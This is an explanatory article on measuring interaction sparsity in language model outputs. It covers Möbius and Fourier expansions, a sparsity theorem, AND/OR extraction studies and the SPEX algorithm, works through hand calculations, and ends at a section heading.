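# Measuring interaction sparsity in large language models with hundreds of input tokens

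## What does it mean for a language model's output to depend on few interactions?

A large language model takes in text and computes probabilities for the next words or, if trained as a classifier, a score for each label. To find which parts of a prompt produced an output, researchers often hide some of the words, run the model again and record the change. After enough runs, they can write the output as a sum of contributions from individual words and from pairs, triples and larger groups of words that act jointly. An interaction is a joint contribution that is more than the sum of the separate ones. Interaction sparsity is the hypothesis that, for a given prompt, a few terms in this sum account for nearly all of the variation in the output.

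The hypothesis matters for two practical reasons. If an output depends on only a hundred or so terms, a person can read the whole list, which would be impossible with a million. Methods that look for interactions in long prompts also assume sparsity. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that finds large interactions among hundreds of words without testing every combination, and they warn that it can fail where the underlying structure is not sparse.

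### One prompt, many masks

The film review "Her acting never fails to impress" is a running example in this literature. Here, each of its six words is an input unit, a piece of input that the experimenter masks as a whole. Other studies use tokens, sentences or entire documents as units. A mask specifies which units to keep and which to replace with a placeholder. For example, if a mask replaces "never", the model receives "Her acting [placeholder] fails to impress". Each unit is either kept or replaced, so an input with n units has 2^n possible masks, or 64 for this review.

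The value function f assigns to every set S of kept units a single number computed from the model's output. Each value takes one query, which is a run of the model on one masked input. For sentiment classification, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, the raw score that the classifier turns into a probability. For generated text, they use the log-probability of the model's answer to the full prompt, given only the masked prompt. For a true-or-false question, they subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True".

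The number of interactions an output depends on can change with how the output is measured. Suppose the log-probability of an answer were exactly a constant plus one effect for each of n words. The probability would then be a product of single-word factors, and expanding that product gives a term for every set of words, provided each word has some effect. The same model on the same prompt would need n + 1 terms for the log-probability and 2^n for the probability. Sparsity is therefore a property of a value function, so a claim that a model is sparse has to specify which output value was measured.

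### Two ways of writing the sum

The Möbius coefficient of a set S is the effect that appears when all units of S are present together, over and above the effects of all its smaller subsets. With |S| for the number of units in S, the definition is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

and the coefficients add back up to the value function:

f(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

According to *shapiq* (2024), the paper for a software library that computes such quantities, the Möbius coefficients are the only numbers with this recovery property. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends. They are also called AND interactions, because m(T) enters the sum only if every unit in T is present. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) defines an interaction as a Harsanyi dividend and uses "sparsity" to mean that a small number of these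 dividends reproduce the network's output with low error.

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed Möbius coefficients for the review using a version of BERT, an early language model, further trained on film reviews. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair had a strongly positive one. All the coefficients summed to +0.98, a clearly positive verdict. When the researchers masked "never", every term containing it dropped out and the rest summed to −0.96.

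The other expansion uses parity terms. Fix a set T and count how many of its units a mask keeps. The parity term of T equals +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, which is the logical operation XOR in the notation of plus and minus one. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the weight of that term. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a paper on a successor to SPEX, give the pair of formulas as

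F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), summed over all S ⊆ N,

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all T ⊆ N,

where N is the set of all n units. A Möbius term is off until its set is complete. A Fourier term is never off, and a mask can change only its sign. The first-order coefficients, those of single units, have a simple reading all the same: −2F({i}) is the average change in f from keeping unit i instead of masking it, over all possible masks of the other units. Game theorists know this average as the Banzhaf value.

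Either set of coefficients determines the other. In their appendix Kang and colleagues state the conversion from Fourier to Möbius,

m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all T ⊇ S,

and two further identities there combine to give the way back:

F(S) = (−1)^|S| Σ 2^(−|T|) m(T), summed over all T ⊇ S.

### A calculation by hand

If we keep four words of the review fixed and allow only "never" and "fails" to be masked, there are four possible masks. The values of f below are invented to keep the numbers round, but they follow the pattern in BERT, where either word alone lowers the score but both together do not.

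| Set of words | f with only these of the two kept | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| never | −1 | −3 | −0.5 |
| fails | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| never, fails | 3 | 8 | 2 |

In the Möbius column, the first coefficient is 2, the value with neither word. Adding "never" alone moves f from 2 to −1, so its coefficient is −3. Adding "fails" alone moves f from 2 to −2, so its coefficient is −4. The pair's coefficient is the value with both words, minus the two values with one word, plus the value with neither, which gives 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works out the general form of this two-variable formula. As a check, the four coefficients add up to the value with both words, 2 − 3 − 4 + 8 = 3.

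Each Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the same four values. The constant term is the plain average, (2 − 1 − 2 + 3)/4 = 0.5. For "never", the two values for inputs that include the word take a minus sign, which gives (2 + 1 − 2 − 3)/4 = −0.5. The same rule for "fails" gives (2 − 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 0. For the pair, the values for inputs with exactly one of the two words take the minus sign, which gives (2 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2. These coefficients are consistent with the conversion formula, which gives (−2)² × 2 = 8 for the pair and −2 × (−0.5 + 2) = −3 for "never".

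The zero for "fails" is consistent with its Möbius coefficient of −4. "Fails" lowers f by 4 when "never" is absent and raises it by 4 when "never" is present, so its average effect is zero, while the Möbius coefficient measures only its effect when "never" is absent. The Shapley value, a popular score for single words, splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its set. It gives "never" −3 + 4 = 1 and "fails" −4 + 4 = 0. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that "fails" is irrelevant, although masking it in the full sentence lowers f from 3 to −1.

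### Sparse and low-order are different properties

The order of a term is the number of units in its set. "Few interactions" can mean that few terms matter or that only small sets matter, and papers often claim both. In a plain-language account of their work, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two. They use "sparsity" for the observation that relatively few interactions drive the output, and "low-degreeness" for the observation that those interactions typically involve few features. Low-degree means the same as low-order.

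A function can be sparse without being low-order, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a prompt has 400 words, and f is +1 when a mask keeps an even number of the first fifty words and −1 when it keeps an odd number. This function is sparse because it has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but that coefficient has order fifty. Now suppose f is the squared difference between the number of kept words and 200. Expanding the square gives a constant and one parity term for each pair of words, so f has no terms above order two. But there are 79,800 pairs, all with a coefficient of one half, so a short list of them can't approximate f well.

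The distinction between low-order interactions and few interactions hardly matters for a dozen units, because there are only 299 sets of three units or fewer, counting the empty one. With 400 units, a function of order three can have more than ten million terms. Evidence that a model's outputs are low-order is therefore only partial evidence that a person could read the explanation or that an algorithm could find it.

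When an input has hundreds of tokens, the absolute number of non-zero coefficients is an informative measure of sparsity because it can be compared with the number of words or pairs. The percentage is not informative, because it is tiny even when there are many terms. Kang and colleagues report that only about 10^(−100) percent of the coefficients are non-zero in their surrogates, which are simpler functions fitted to the model's outputs on masked inputs. But 400 units have about 2.6 × 10^120 coefficients, so even a surrogate with a billion terms would use fewer than one in 10^111 of them.

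### Sparsity depends on the basis

A function that equals 1 if all of k particular units are present and 0 otherwise has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, equal to 1. The conversion formula turns it into 2^k Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of the k units, with magnitude 2^(−k) and alternating sign. An AND of ten words therefore has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of magnitude 1/1,024.

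Converting from Fourier to Möbius produces just as many coefficients. One parity term on k units, with a Fourier coefficient of 1, becomes a Möbius coefficient of (−2)^|S| for every subset S of those units. For ten units that is again 1,024 coefficients, and the largest is 1,024, although the function only takes the values +1 and −1.

Möbius coefficients amplify noise, because a coefficient of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs without averaging them. If each output has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the coefficient has an error of standard deviation 2^(k/2) σ, or 32σ at order ten. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its error shrinks as more outputs go into it. Kang and colleagues say this amplification of noise is why an earlier algorithm that searched for sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice, and why SPEX uses the Fourier expansion. One can still convert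 the finished surrogate into AND interactions.

Some simple functions are dense in both the Fourier and Möbius expansions. For example, if every sentence in a prompt states the answer, f can be 1 when at least one sentence remains and 0 when none does. All 2^n Fourier coefficients of this function are non-zero, and so are all its Möbius coefficients except that of the empty set. But it has only two non-zero coefficients in a third basis, where each term is 1 if all the units in its set are missing and 0 otherwise. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) uses a function of this form to show how much notions of sparsity can differ. Long documents often contain such redundant text, so a finding that a model's output is "not sparse" may reflect the choice of expansion as much as the model.

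The order of the terms limits how many more of them a change of basis can create. Both conversion formulas sum only over supersets, so a function with no terms above order k in one expansion has none above order k in the other. Each term of order k spreads over at most 2^k sets, so changing the basis multiplies the number of terms by at most 2^k, which is four for a function made of pairs. A function that is sparse and low-order in one expansion is therefore fairly sparse in the other, but whether a high-order function is sparse can depend heavily on the basis.

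### Counting variance

Another advantage of the Fourier expansion is that its coefficients determine exactly how much each term contributes to the variation of the output when the masks are uniform. Uniform masks keep each unit independently with probability one half, so all 2^n masks are equally likely.

Multiply the parity terms of two sets T and U. A unit that belongs to both contributes two changes of sign, which cancel. The product is therefore the parity term of the units that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If there are any such units, this term is +1 on half of all masks and −1 on the other half, and its average is zero. If T and U are the same set, the product is always 1. Now square the Fourier sum for f and average over all masks. Every cross term vanishes, which leaves

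average of f² = Σ F(T)², summed over all T ⊆ N.

This is Parseval's identity. The average of f itself is F(∅), the coefficient of the empty set, because every other parity term averages to zero. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(f) = Σ F(T)², summed over all T ≠ ∅.

In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) derives both results and groups the squares by set size, calling each total the weight at that level. The variance captured by order k is then the sum of F(T)² over all sets T of one to k units, divided by the sum over all non-empty sets.

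In the example with invented values, the four outputs have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4.25. The squared coefficients of the two words and the pair are 0.25, 0 and 4, which add up to the variance. The first-order terms therefore account for 6 percent of the variance and the pair for the other 94 percent. An AND of ten words has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,023 non-constant Fourier coefficients, all equal in size. Only 55 of these have order one or two, so those two orders account for 5.4 percent of the variance.

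Researchers cannot compute these sums for a long prompt, so they fit a surrogate f̂ and test how well it predicts. The usual measure is faithfulness, or R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)², with both sums over all masks,

where f̄ is the mean of f. A perfect surrogate scores 1 and a surrogate that always predicts the mean scores 0. In practice a random sample of masks stands in for the full sum. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks for each prompt and Butler and colleagues, in *ProxySPEX*, use 1,000. Because uniform masks remove about half of the words, the score describes the model's behaviour on heavily damaged text.

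Parseval's identity connects the two measures. Applied to f̂ − f, it shows that a surrogate's mean squared error is the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients. The best surrogate with terms up to order k therefore uses the true Fourier coefficients up to that order and zero for the rest, and its R² is exactly the variance captured by order k. Similarly, the best surrogate with s terms besides the constant keeps the s coefficients largest in magnitude. The function f is sparse if this surrogate's R² is close to 1 for some small s, which can be measured. For the function with 79,800 equal pairs, the best surrogate with a thousand terms would have an R² of 0.013.

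Truncating a Möbius sum gives no such guarantee. Without the pair term, the Möbius sum in the invented example predicts 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 for the full sentence, where the true value is 3, and R² falls to −2.8. The best first-order surrogate, which predicts 1 if "never" is present and 0 if it is absent, reaches an R² of 0.06 on the same four values.

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues use a variant of the formula that divides by the sum of f² without first subtracting the mean. They note that the two versions are the same when f has mean zero, and they generally define f that way. When the mean isn't zero, the variant can give a high score to a surrogate that explains none of the variation in f. If we add 10 to each of the four invented values, a surrogate that always predicts the mean scores 0.96 on the variant instead of 0.

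### How many interactions there are

Each additional unit doubles the number of masks. The number of possible interactions, one for each set of two or more units, grows at almost the same rate.

| Input units | Masks | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 66 | 220 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 400 | about 2.6 × 10^120 | 79,800 | 10,586,800 |

Computing the coefficients exactly requires evaluating the value function on all 2^n masks, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out for the whole family of such scores in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. At a thousand queries a second, this takes about 17 minutes for n = 20 units and 35 years for n = 40. Exhaustive studies therefore stop near n = 20. Kang and colleagues computed full Möbius transforms at that size, and the benchmark in *shapiq* stores complete results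 only up to n = 16.

Even a search limited to low orders becomes impractical as inputs get longer. A regression on all terms up to order three has more than ten million unknowns at 400 units, and order four adds another billion. In the *SPEX* experiments on film reviews, Kang and colleagues ran the strongest of these enumerating methods up to order four only on reviews of at most 15 words. They could include all triples for reviews of up to 31 words and all pairs for reviews of up to 63. The longest reviews in the test set had more than a thousand words.

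## What do studies with about a dozen input variables show, and does their result extend to long inputs?

An input of ten units has only 1,024 masks, so a researcher can run the model on all of them and compute every Möbius coefficient exactly. Most of the direct evidence for sparsity comes from inputs of about this size. The evidence consists of a theorem giving conditions under which only a few coefficients can be large, and counts of the large coefficients in open models.

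### Three conditions and a bound

The theorem comes from Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, a revised version of the *Sparse Symbolic Concepts* paper mentioned above. The value function f is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. Let g(j) be the average of f(S) − f(∅) over all masks that keep exactly j units, so that g(j) is the confidence the model gains, on average, from seeing j units of the input. The three conditions are:

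1. No interaction involves more than M units: m(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
2. Average confidence rises as the model sees more of the input: g(i) ≤ g(j) whenever i ≤ j.
3. Average confidence falls only gradually under masking: g(i) ≥ (i/j)^p g(j) whenever i ≤ j, for some constant p > 0.

Half of the units must yield at least 50 percent of the confidence if p is 1, and at least 35 percent if p is 1.5.

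The proof works with A(k), the sum of all Möbius coefficients of order k. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k units out of n. A mask that keeps j units contains a given set of k units with probability C(j,k)/C(n,k), which gives

g(j) = Σ A(k) C(j,k)/C(n,k), summed over k from 1 to M.

The second and third conditions keep this curve between zero and j^p g(1), which limits the size of the sums A(k). Ren and colleagues show that each sum is at most of order n^(p+δ) g(1), where the correction δ depends on how the effects divide among the orders.

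A limit on a sum does not yet limit a count, because positive and negative coefficients can cancel. Let η(k) be the sum of the order-k coefficients divided by the sum of their absolute values. The absolute values then add up to |A(k)|/|η(k)|. Call an interaction salient if its coefficient has an absolute value of at least τ. The number of salient interactions of order k is then at most of order

g(1) n^(p+δ) / (τ |η(k)|).

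Ren and colleagues argue that the conditions describe ordinary tasks. An AND of 100 words has no effect when any one word is missing, and they regard this as overfitting that a model would seldom learn. Real inputs are often incomplete, so a well-trained model should lose confidence gradually as parts of the input disappear. On this view, sparsity comes from the task and does not depend on the architecture or on how many of the network's weights are zero.

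They tested this on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, using ten words from each sentence as the units. They set τ at 5 percent of the largest coefficient.

| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Salient interactions (mean) | Bound (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

The exponent p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. In the sentences that violated the second condition, the three models averaged 43, 80 and 66 salient interactions, more than in the other sentences but still a small fraction of the 1,024 possible interactions. The experiment barely tests the first condition, because with n = 10 and M = 9 that condition excludes only the interaction among all ten words. The plots of interaction strength by order support the first condition better, since they show strengths close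 to zero at high orders in all three models.

Ren and colleagues also list cases in which the coefficients are not sparse: random noise in the outputs, outputs that depend on the parity of the number of kept units, periodic functions of the input, and tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A large OR, as when any one of many blue patches is enough to recognise the sky, also produces many Möbius coefficients. They argue that such an OR is really one concept, and that the rest of the output is likely to be sparse once the OR is separated out.

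### From 12 units to 400

The bound grows with the number of input units, n, as n^(p+δ). With δ set to zero, going from 12 to 400 units raises n^p from about 9 to 220 for p = 0.9, and from about 42 to 8,000 for p = 1.5. If all other factors stay the same, the permitted number of salient interactions at each order therefore grows 23-fold in the first case and 192-fold in the second. The average bounds in the table, which are for ten words, would become roughly 5,000 to 74,000 at 400 units. An algorithm could handle that many interactions, which are a tiny fraction of the 2^400 possible ones, but nobody could read through them all, and the upper figure is close to the total number of pairs, 79,800.

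The other factors need not stay the same. If g(1) equals τ and p is 1.5, the bound on pairs at 400 units is 8,000/|η|, which exceeds the total number of pairs once |η| falls below 0.1. Ren and colleagues treat strong cancellation, where |η| is small, as an extreme case and note that the bound stays far below C(n,k) unless |η| is exponentially small. This is right for high orders, but the number of pairs grows only as n², so moderate cancellation is enough to make the bound on pairs uninformative.

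A limit on the number of large coefficients also doesn't limit the sum of the small ones. Suppose that each of 400 words has a coefficient of 1 and each pair a coefficient of 0.0049. All three conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1.5, and every pair is far below the threshold of 0.05. Yet on the full prompt the pairs together contribute 391 to the output, and the words contribute 400. Someone who kept only the salient terms would lose almost half of the output. This function is simple enough that a first-order surrogate refitted to its values would have an R² above 0.999, but the number of salient Möbius coefficients is not enough to tell whether a function is this simple. With ten units there are at most 1,024 coefficients, so the small ones can add up to much less.

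Ren and colleagues tested the conditions only on single sentences, and there are particular reasons to doubt that they hold for long prompts. If a document states the answer many times, the output behaves like a large OR, which violates the first condition. If the answer requires two facts from different places, showing a single unit alone adds nothing to the output, so g(1) is zero. The third condition then fails for every p, because it requires g(1) to be at least g(n)/n^p. The output in this second case could still have just one non-zero Möbius coefficient, so a failed condition means only that the theorem does not apply, not that there are many interactions.

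### Adding OR terms

Three papers from 2026 extract interactions from newer language models. They use both AND terms and OR terms to handle redundant words. An OR term adds its effect when a mask keeps at least one unit in its set. In "The service was terrible and the food was awful", either adjective alone may be enough to signal a negative review, and one OR term can represent this.

The method splits the value function into two parts, f = f_and + f_or, with

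f_and(S) = f(S)/2 + γ(S) and f_or(S) = f(S)/2 − γ(S).

The AND coefficients are the Möbius coefficients of f_and. The OR coefficients come from the same formula, applied to f_or with the roles of kept and masked units exchanged and the sign reversed. An optimiser chooses the numbers γ(S), one for each mask, to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR coefficients, a standard way of pushing as many coefficients as possible towards zero. Two of the papers also let the optimiser change each output by up to 1 percent of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input, so that small fluctuations are not counted as interactions.

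Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, applied the method to 50 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they masked words in the question and the options and kept the surrounding template fixed. They found that the largest 3 to 5 percent of the 2^(n+1) AND and OR terms nearly reproduce the model's output on every mask. They do not give the usual number of units, n, but both worked examples have 13. For longer instructions, they kept n small by treating function words as fixed background and merging words into phrases, so that "bald or balding" counts as one unit.

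Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared 16 models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They randomly chose ten meaningful words from each prompt and left all other words in place, which takes 1,024 queries per prompt, one for each subset of the ten words. They report that the number of interactions is usually 50 to 150. In their appendix on sparsity, they pool the interactions from 20 prompts for each model and dataset and sort them by strength. In every case, the strength drops steeply and then stays close to zero.

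Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study how interactions change during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. They too cite 50 to 150 interactions as typical, and they check sparsity on 20 inputs per setting. They do not state how many words they sample from the prompt, but they say that fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough to capture how a model arrives at its output.

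These results are not fully independent of each other or of the theorem. Quanshi Zhang co-authored three of the four papers and Wen Shen co-authored two, and all four papers build on the same extraction method.

### Which part of the match is evidence?

All three papers cite "universal matching", the property that the AND and OR terms together reproduce the model's output on all 2^n masks. With all terms included, this is an identity that holds for every choice of γ and every value function, including one with random outputs. It is therefore not evidence about language models, although the papers present it as a guarantee that the interactions are faithful to the model. The informative result is that a small fraction of the terms nearly reproduces the outputs.

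Some of that sparsity comes from the method. There are about twice as many coefficients as outputs, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and the optimiser searches for one with a small sum of absolute values. Minimising that sum is a linear programme, and whatever the outputs, it has a solution in which at least half of the coefficients are exactly zero. Some of the long tail of near-zero coefficients is therefore expected. Shuffling the outputs among the masks and repeating the extraction would provide a control, but the three papers do not report one.

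Even so, 3 to 5 percent is far less than half. With 13 units there are 16,384 AND and OR terms, and the top 3 percent, or 492 terms, nearly match 8,192 outputs. That is about one coefficient for every 17 outputs. No choice of 492 terms could do this for unrelated random numbers, so the models' outputs on these inputs must have a good deal of structure.

It is harder to say what kind of structure this is, because the number of terms alone does not distinguish a sparse function from a low-order one. Thirteen units have only 377 sets of one, two or three units, so a list of 492 terms could include all of them and still have room for 115 more. Ten units have 55 sets of one or two units and 175 sets of up to three, so 50 to 150 interactions are about as many as a model would need if it used every pair or most triples. The lists that Qin and colleagues extract also include high-order terms, so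 they are not just lists of all small sets.

The match is also measured on the same outputs used to compute the coefficients. Every coefficient depends on the complete table of 2^n outputs, so no masks remain for testing predictions. With about a dozen variables this is a minor weakness, because the table already covers every possible mask. With 400 units, a surrogate has to predict outputs for masks that the model has never processed, which is a much harder test.

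### From ten selected words to the whole prompt

When Lou and colleagues vary ten words of a longer prompt, the remaining words stay visible throughout. This changes the meaning of the coefficients. Let B be the set of background words. For a set S of selected words, the Möbius coefficient that the experiment measures is

Σ m(S ∪ U), summed over all U ⊆ B,

where m refers to the whole prompt. In a prompt of 400 words, each measured coefficient is thus a sum of 2^390 coefficients of the full function. If two selected words interact only in the presence of five background words, the experiment records a pair, although the interaction has order seven.

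The full function therefore has at least as many non-zero Möbius coefficients as the experiment finds, because every non-zero sum needs at least one non-zero term. A dense pattern among ten selected words would have been evidence against sparsity in the whole prompt. The sparse pattern that the experiments found is compatible with both a sparse full function and one with a very large number of terms.

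The choice of words may also matter. Lou and colleagues first remove articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and for long instructions Qin and colleagues remove the words on a standard list of stop words. That list includes "not", which one would expect to interact with its neighbours. Qin and colleagues report that their conclusions about prompt sensitivity stayed the same with the reduced inputs. This supports removing the words for their purpose, but it does not show how many interactions those words take part in.

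It is also unclear whether the percentage or the number of terms stays constant as inputs grow. The papers report the same finding sometimes as a percentage of all terms and sometimes as a count. For ten units the two agree, since 5 percent of 2,048 AND and OR terms is about 102. The table starts from about a hundred terms at ten units and shows how many there would be for longer inputs under several scaling rules.

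| How the number of terms grows | 10 units | 13 units | 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| As n^0.9 | 100 | 127 | about 2,800 |
| As n^1.5 | 100 | 148 | about 25,300 |
| All sets of one to three units | 175 | 377 | 10,667,000 |
| 5 percent of all AND and OR terms | 102 | 819 | about 2.6 × 10^119 |

All of these rules roughly fit the reported range of 50 to 150 at ten units, but at 400 units they differ by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. The explanation of a long prompt could be short enough for a person to read in a few minutes under the first rule, or too large for any computer to store under the last. The result for 13 units doesn't determine which rule holds either, because Qin and colleagues show only that 492 to 819 terms are enough, not that a hundred would be too few.

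Researchers could settle part of the question with existing algorithms by extracting the interactions for 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 units of the same prompts and plotting the number of terms needed to reach a fixed R². Sixteen units would require 65,536 queries per prompt, which is feasible for a small model. None of the three papers includes such a plot.

### The case from shared interactions

The best evidence that the extracted interactions reflect something real in the models comes from comparing models. Lou and colleagues gave the same prompt to two models, extracted the interactions behind the same next word, and counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both with the same sign. They found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prompt and 58 to 78 that were not shared. If each model had 80 salient terms scattered at random among about 2,000, one or two would be shared. The observed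 counts range from barely above this chance level to far above it.

The shared interactions were also stronger on average, involved fewer words and mostly pushed the output in one direction. Among the more advanced models, they accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the prediction score, on a measure that compares their net contribution with that of the other interactions. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, within a single model, the interactions that remained after fine-tuning were few and mostly of low order, and predicted the target word better on their own than the discarded ones did. These patterns would be unlikely if the interactions were an artefact of the optimiser.

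These results suggest a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which perhaps ten or twenty simple interactions account for most of the model's output and the rest are close to noise. The same results may also limit the theorem's usefulness. The unshared interactions are the large majority, and Lou and colleagues report that their positive and negative effects largely cancel. Zhang and colleagues find nearly complete cancellation among the interactions that fine-tuning removes. Both papers pool all orders and both types of term, so their measure isn't the same as η(k). But cancellation on this scale suggests that the case Ren and colleagues treat as extreme may be common, which would make their bound weak.

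Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues make similar suggestions for handling long inputs: treating phrases or sentences as units, studying only a few important words, or using the algorithms of Kang and colleagues and their successors. Larger units reduce the number of input variables, but they also change the function whose sparsity is being measured. The algorithms assume sparsity, so citing them shows only that the computation would be feasible if long inputs were sparse. Only the results of running the algorithms can show whether long inputs are sparse.

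### Small changes to the template

Qin and colleagues measured how much the interactions change when the prompt changes in ways that should make no difference. They put each question into five templates that differ only in letter case and punctuation, such as "Answers:" versus "ANSWERS:" or "A." versus "A)". They extracted interactions among the same words in every template.

Many of the salient interactions changed substantially under the new template. In one example, a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the coefficient of "lay" and "eggs" moved only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the coefficient of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which contains the logic of the question, went from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the dataset, when the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign. Another 43 to 47 percent kept their sign but more than doubled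 or fell to less than half. Only 3 to 7 percent stayed roughly the same. When the answer did not change, the interactions were steadier, but most of them still reversed their sign or changed by more than a factor of two.

Qin and colleagues compare models by dividing the change in each salient coefficient by the average of its two absolute values, then taking the mean. A coefficient that reverses its sign scores 2, and one that grows fourfold scores 1.2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). Scores were lower, indicating more stable coefficients, for larger models, instruction-tuned models, and prompts with a few worked examples. The improvement was mainly in low-order interactions, which were already the most stable. High-order interactions remained unstable almost everywhere.

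The extraction method alone could produce some of this instability. Möbius coefficients amplify noise more at higher orders, so small changes in the outputs would produce the pattern that Qin and colleagues observe. The split into AND and OR terms is also not unique. For example, a function that adds 1 for each of two words present can be described exactly by two first-order terms of size 1, or by one AND term and one OR term on the pair, each also of size 1. The absolute values sum to 2 in both cases, so the optimiser does not favour either description, and a slight change in the outputs might switch it from one to the other.

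However, the method probably doesn't explain all of the instability. The instability score is higher for models that change their answers more often between templates, so it tracks a real property of their behaviour. Whatever the causes, the number of salient interactions can stay small while which interactions are salient changes. A sparse explanation may therefore be accurate for one wording and format of a prompt but misleading for a version that differs by a colon.

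## How can interactions among hundreds of words be found without testing every combination?

The obvious way to find interactions is to list every set of up to d words and fit one coefficient to each. The usual tool is the LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. The number of queries is manageable, because in sparse regression the number of measurements grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. The obstacle is computation, because the regression works with a table that has one entry for each combination of a query and a candidate term. With 400 words and 35,000 queries, this table has 2.8 billion entries for all pairs, 370 billion if we include triples, and about 3 × 10^15 if we include all sets of up to five words.

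SPEX (Spectral Explainer) finds the sets of words that matter without listing every combination. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that the model's outputs encode these sets, then recover the sets from the outputs with decoding methods from digital communications.

### Sorting coefficients into bins

SPEX starts by drawing b random sets of words, where each word has a one-half probability of being in each set. The prompt starts fully masked, and each set acts as a switch that flips all its words between masked and kept. With b = 8, the 256 possible switch settings give 256 masks, nearly all of which keep about half of the words.

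A switch reverses the sign of the parity term of a set T if the two sets have an odd number of words in common, and otherwise leaves it alone. If two sets of words respond to all eight switches in the same way, the 256 outputs cannot tell them apart, and only the sum of their Fourier coefficients affects the outputs. In signal processing this merging is known as aliasing. Eight switches allow 256 patterns of response, so all 2^400 coefficients of a 400-word prompt fall into 256 bins. If U(j) is the value of the bin with response pattern j, then

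U(j) = Σ F(T), summed over all T in bin j.

A Fourier transform over the eight switches, instead of the 400 words, computes all 256 sums from the 256 outputs.

If only a few hundred coefficients are large, many bins contain exactly one of them, and the value of such a bin is close to that coefficient. But each bin contains about 2^392 sets, and its value alone does not show which set has the large coefficient.

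### Reading a set from its signs

To identify the set, SPEX chooses some words P, flips them in all 256 masks and runs the model again. This shift leaves the size of every coefficient unchanged but reverses the sign of those whose sets contain an odd number of words from P:

U_P(j) = Σ (−1)^|P∩T| F(T), summed over all T in bin j.

In a bin with one large coefficient, the value therefore either stays about the same or changes sign. If P is a single word, a sign change means the word belongs to the set.

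The four-word prompt "never fails to impress" is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose f has only two non-zero Fourier coefficients, with invented values of 3 for the set {never, fails} and −1 for {never, impress}. The output is 2 for the full text, −4 for "fails" alone and 4 for "impress" alone. The algorithm starts without any of this information.

We use one switch, b = 1, with the set {never, to}. One mask keeps no words and gives output 2, and the other keeps "never … to" and gives output −2. Half the sum of the outputs is 0, the value of bin 0, which contains the eight sets with neither or both of the words "never" and "to". Half the difference is 2, the value of bin 1, which contains the eight sets with exactly one of these words. Both non-zero coefficients, 3 and −1, are in bin 1, and their sum is the bin's value, 2. Next, we flip each word in turn.

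| Word flipped | Output, switch off | Output, switch on | Bin 1 | Bin 1 after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| never | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| fails | −4 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| to | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| impress | 4 | −4 | 4 | 1 |

Compared with the first row, bin 1 changes sign for "never" and "fails" and keeps its sign for "to" and "impress". These signs identify the set {never, fails}, even though the bin contains a second coefficient, because the larger coefficient determines every sign. To estimate the larger coefficient's size, we undo the sign changes in the four shifted values and average them, (2 + 4 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3. The smaller coefficient's contributions cancel exactly in this example, but in general averaging only shrinks them.

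Now we subtract the term we found from every row, using its sign in that row. The last column shows the result. Its first entry is −1, and the sign changes for "never" and "impress", so the set is {never, impress}. Undoing the sign changes gives −1 in all four rows, so the coefficient is −1. Subtracting this second term leaves nothing in the bin. The ten runs used eight of the sixteen possible masks, since two runs repeated earlier masks.

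### Message passing

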